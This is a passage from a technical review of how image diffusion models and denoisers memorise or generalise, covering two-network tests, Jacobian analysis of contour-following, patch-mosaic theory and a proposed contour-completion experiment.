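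With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of its own training faces, so the two networks' faces differed. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble any image in either training set. With training sets of that size, the networks also removed noise equally well from training images and new ones.

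The number of images needed to prevent copying depends on the network and its training. A small network that Majhi and Bagchi trained on 200 small photographs of objects copied training images in 401 of 500 samples. Two networks trained on 1,000 such photographs copied only 2 and 6 times. But in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) classified 92.2% of samples as memorised from a different network trained on 1,000 photographs from the same collection. They counted a sample as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

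Dodson and colleagues also traced the copying to medium noise levels. When they replaced this denoiser at those levels with one trained on 50,000 images, memorisation fell from 92.2% to zero. The opposite replacement raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swapping the denoisers only at very high or very low noise made almost no difference. A denoiser can therefore seem free of stored images at one noise level and still reproduce them at another, so a two-network test of contours should cover several levels.

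### Patterns that follow a contour

To find out what the networks trained on 100,000 faces had learned, Kadkhodaie and colleagues analysed the denoiser's Jacobian. This is a table that lists, for every input pixel and every output pixel, how much the output changes when the input becomes slightly brighter. The researchers had built their denoisers without added constants, so multiplying the Jacobian by the noisy image *y* gives the denoiser's output. Treating the Jacobian as symmetric, which is approximately true, one can write

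f(y) = Σₖ λₖ (y · eₖ) eₖ

Each eigenvector eₖ is a pattern of light and dark across the image. The dot product measures how strongly the pattern is present in *y*, and λₖ determines how much of it the denoiser keeps.

An image of two neighbouring pixels with values 5 and 3 is the sum of (4, 4), a pattern that brightens both pixels equally, and (1, −1), a pattern that brightens one and darkens the other. If the denoiser keeps all of the first pattern and a tenth of the second, its output is (4.1, 3.9). This nearly averages the pixels, which removes noise if they belong to one smooth surface but would blur an edge between them.

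In the trained denoiser, the patterns depended on the image and oscillated along the contours of the face and across its smooth regions. The network therefore selectively preserved variation along edges.

The patterns follow whatever contour the image contains, which favours a geometric regularity. A fixed template of a face would not adapt to a new jawline. The behaviour is also unlikely to come from individual training images, because the networks in each pair were trained on separate faces. But all the training images were faces, so both networks could have learned a flexible template for faces.

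Two experiments with artificial images make that less likely. In the first, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on random smooth regions separated by smooth contours. For images like these, mathematicians have worked out how fast the error of the best possible denoiser falls as the noise decreases. The squared error is proportional to

σ^(2α/(α+1))

where σ is the amount of noise and α is the smoothness of the regions and contours. With α = 4, halving the noise should reduce the error about threefold. The networks came close to the theoretical rates, and their patterns again ran along the contours.

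In the second experiment, every training image showed a disc, and the images varied only in the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser needs only five patterns, one for each way the image can vary, which amounts to using an adjustable disc template. The network learned those five patterns but also kept others that rippled around the disc's edge and across the background, which made it slightly worse than the ideal at removing noise.

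The extra patterns cannot have been a useful response to the training images, so the researchers attribute them to a built-in tendency of the network. Convolutional networks may therefore follow contours partly because of how they are built, which complicates the case that they learned this regularity from natural scenes. The networks did much worse when the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, so the tendency does rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

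All these contours were also visible, though noisy, so the denoisers had no gaps to fill. Yun and colleagues studied a denoiser that did join separate striped patches, but they did not compare networks trained on separate images.

### Agreement without contours

Two denoisers can produce similar faces without having learned anything about edges. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained convolutional networks and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. Given the same noise, the networks produced similar faces, whichever set they had trained on. But so did a simple linear denoiser,

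D(y) = μ + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

which uses only the average training image μ and the covariances C, which record how the brightness of each pixel varies with that of every other. I is the identity matrix. If a pattern has variance 9 in the training images and the noise variance is 1, the denoiser keeps 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of it. For a pattern with variance 1, it keeps half.

Large sets of faces have almost the same average and covariances, which explains much of the networks' agreement. When the researchers split the faces so that these statistics differed, networks trained on the two sets agreed much less. The linear account is incomplete. Generated faces closer to the linear prediction tended to agree better across training sets, but the correlation was only 0.244, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

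This weakens the evidence from the matching faces, but not the evidence from the Jacobian. The linear denoiser's Jacobian is C(C + σ²I)⁻¹, which is the same for every input image, so its patterns cannot follow the contour of a particular face the way the patterns in Kadkhodaie's network did.

The theory also predicts that networks need more training images to learn low-variance patterns, which carry much of an image's fine detail. Two networks might therefore produce slightly different contours because neither had enough data, even if neither had memorised anything.

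### Mosaics of training patches

A network can also store pieces much smaller than a whole image or object. A diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly could only reproduce its training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) asked how a convolutional network's structure prevents this. At each step, the network calculates the change to a pixel from a limited neighbourhood around it, and it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

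Under these two constraints, one can calculate the best possible denoiser without training a network. It compares the noisy neighbourhood of each pixel with every patch of the same size in the training images. Leaving out a rescaling of the images, its estimate for the pixel is

Σₚ wₚcₚ, where wₚ is proportional to exp(−|y − p|² / 2σ²)

Here *y* is the noisy neighbourhood, *p* is a training patch, cₚ is the value of that patch's central pixel, and the weights add up to 1. With only two patches, at squared distances of 2 and 6 from *y*, and σ equal to 1, the weights are 88% and 12%. If the closer patch has a white centre (1) and the other a black one (0), the estimate is 0.88. Different parts of the picture can come to match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic that matches no single training image.

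Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the neighbourhood size at each noise level to match trained networks, then predicted individual images from the same starting noise. For the best network on each of four sets of small images, the median r² (the share of pixel variation that the prediction explained) was between 0.94 and 0.96. The theory also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop without regard to how many legs are already there.

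A five-pixel patch can hold a piece of an edge but not the outline of a pair of trousers. A network could therefore continue an edge by combining many short stored pieces. The experiments with random paths and blobs did not rule this out either.

Smooth contours can emerge even when no stored patch contains an edge. In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set has one completely black image and one completely white one, and the neighbourhood is 3 by 3 pixels. The finished images contain black and white regions in which every pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. A straight border satisfies this rule, but a right-angled black corner breaks it, because the neighbourhood of the pixel at its tip has four black pixels, including the tip itself, and five white ones. The borders are therefore blunted where they would otherwise form such corners.

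Predicting a network's output correctly does not show that the network stores patches, because a compact rule for continuing edges might produce almost the same pictures. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference for whole images in a simple two-layer denoiser. When the denoiser was trained on five faces, its weights contained those faces. When it was trained on 10,000, its weights instead captured statistics of the set. In larger diffusion models, the Jacobian near a memorised image had only a few strong patterns, and the image itself dominated them. The researchers expect real models to memorise where similar training images are scarce and to generalise where they are plentiful. A similar analysis of small patches could show whether a network has stored pieces of edges.

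The patch theory also fits some networks less well. For a network with attention, the median r² on one set of photographs fell to about 0.77, still better than the 0.48 for a model that reproduced whole training images. Kamb and Ganguli observed that this network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic of patches that the theory predicted. For faces, one convolutional network matched a version of the theory in which each patch can appear only where it appeared in training. Storing an eye together with its usual position is closer to having a template of a face than storing the eye alone.

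*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* develops a similar account by combining denoisers that each work on a small region. It reports a closer match to networks' outputs than earlier methods achieved.

### Locality from the training images

Kamb and Ganguli traced the small neighbourhoods to the structure of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the neighbourhoods come from the images. In ordinary photographs, the brightness of nearby pixels is strongly correlated, and the correlation is much weaker between distant pixels. The best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, therefore also relies mainly on nearby pixels.

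Lukoianov and colleagues' theory predicts that different training images should produce different neighbourhoods. Mirafzali and Marinescu's survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), describes two results that support this prediction. For faces aligned to the same position, the influence on a pixel extends to distant parts of the image. When Lukoianov and colleagues changed the pixel statistics of a training set in ways people could not notice, the trained networks' patterns of influence changed too. Adding neighbourhoods calculated from the data to Kamb and Ganguli's formula also improved its predictions. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) likewise looks for the source of locality in the data, using the idea of phases from physics.

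These results suggest that the explanation lies more in regularities that a network learns from images. But a correlation between the brightness of nearby pixels is much simpler than a preference for edges on a smooth curve. It explains why a network relies on nearby pixels, but not why it would continue a contour in a particular direction. This explanation is compatible with the built-in tendency that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found for discs, since they studied the patterns along contours, while Lukoianov's group studied how far a pixel's influence reaches.

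Agreement between the two networks also doesn't rule out patch storage. Almost any large set of photographs contains pieces of straight and gently curved edge, so two networks that continued contours by combining such pieces would agree even if their training sets shared no images.

### Applying the test to contours

None of these studies applied the two-network test to contour completion. Meehan and colleagues mainly inferred object labels, though their definition of memorisation explicitly includes shape. Kadkhodaie's and Wang's groups compared whole generated faces. Li's group measured completed contours, but they retrained two copies of one masked autoencoder, so both copies had already learned from the same photographs.

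A direct test would use two masked autoencoders trained from random weights on separate halves of a photograph collection, with near-duplicates removed. The experimenter would hide part of an object's outline in a photograph from the first half, have both networks fill it in, and score the drawn edges against the real ones with boundary F1. Repeating this with photographs from the second half would cancel out any general difference in quality between the networks.

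The choice of hidden stretch matters because memory and good continuation predict the same contour when the real outline follows a smooth curve. If the outline has an unexpected bump or notch, good continuation predicts the wrong contour, so a network that draws the bump probably got it from another source. Suppose the network trained on the photograph scores 0.62 on smooth stretches and 0.35 on bumps, while the other network scores 0.60 and 0.15. Training on the photograph then adds 0.20 for bumps but only 0.02 for smooth stretches. The first network has memorised some outlines but hardly needs them to complete a smooth one.

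A linear prediction would be a useful baseline here too. It fills in the hidden pixels as

μₕ + Cₕᵥ Cᵥᵥ⁻¹ (v − μᵥ)

where *v* contains the visible pixels, μₕ and μᵥ are the average values of the hidden and visible pixels, Cₕᵥ contains the covariances between hidden and visible pixels, and Cᵥᵥ those among the visible ones. Agreement between the networks would count as evidence of a learned rule for contours only to the extent that it went beyond this prediction.

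A test for category templates would have to leave a whole category, such as bicycles, out of one network's training set. If that network completed a hidden part of a bicycle frame as well as a network trained with bicycles, the task would not require a stored bicycle. If it did worse, the cause might be the missing template or a change in the general statistics of its training images, which Wang's group found to reduce agreement. A third network, trained with bicycles but without some other photographs, could help separate these causes if removing those photographs shifted the average and covariances about as much as removing the bicycles did.

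Testing for stored pieces of edge would take a different experiment, probably with artificial drawings. An experimenter could train a network on curves with no edges tilted between 40° and 50°, then hide the middle of a line tilted at 45°. If the network completed the line accurately, it could not have inserted a stored piece of edge at that tilt. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have learned a rule for continuing edges that works only at the tilts it trained on.
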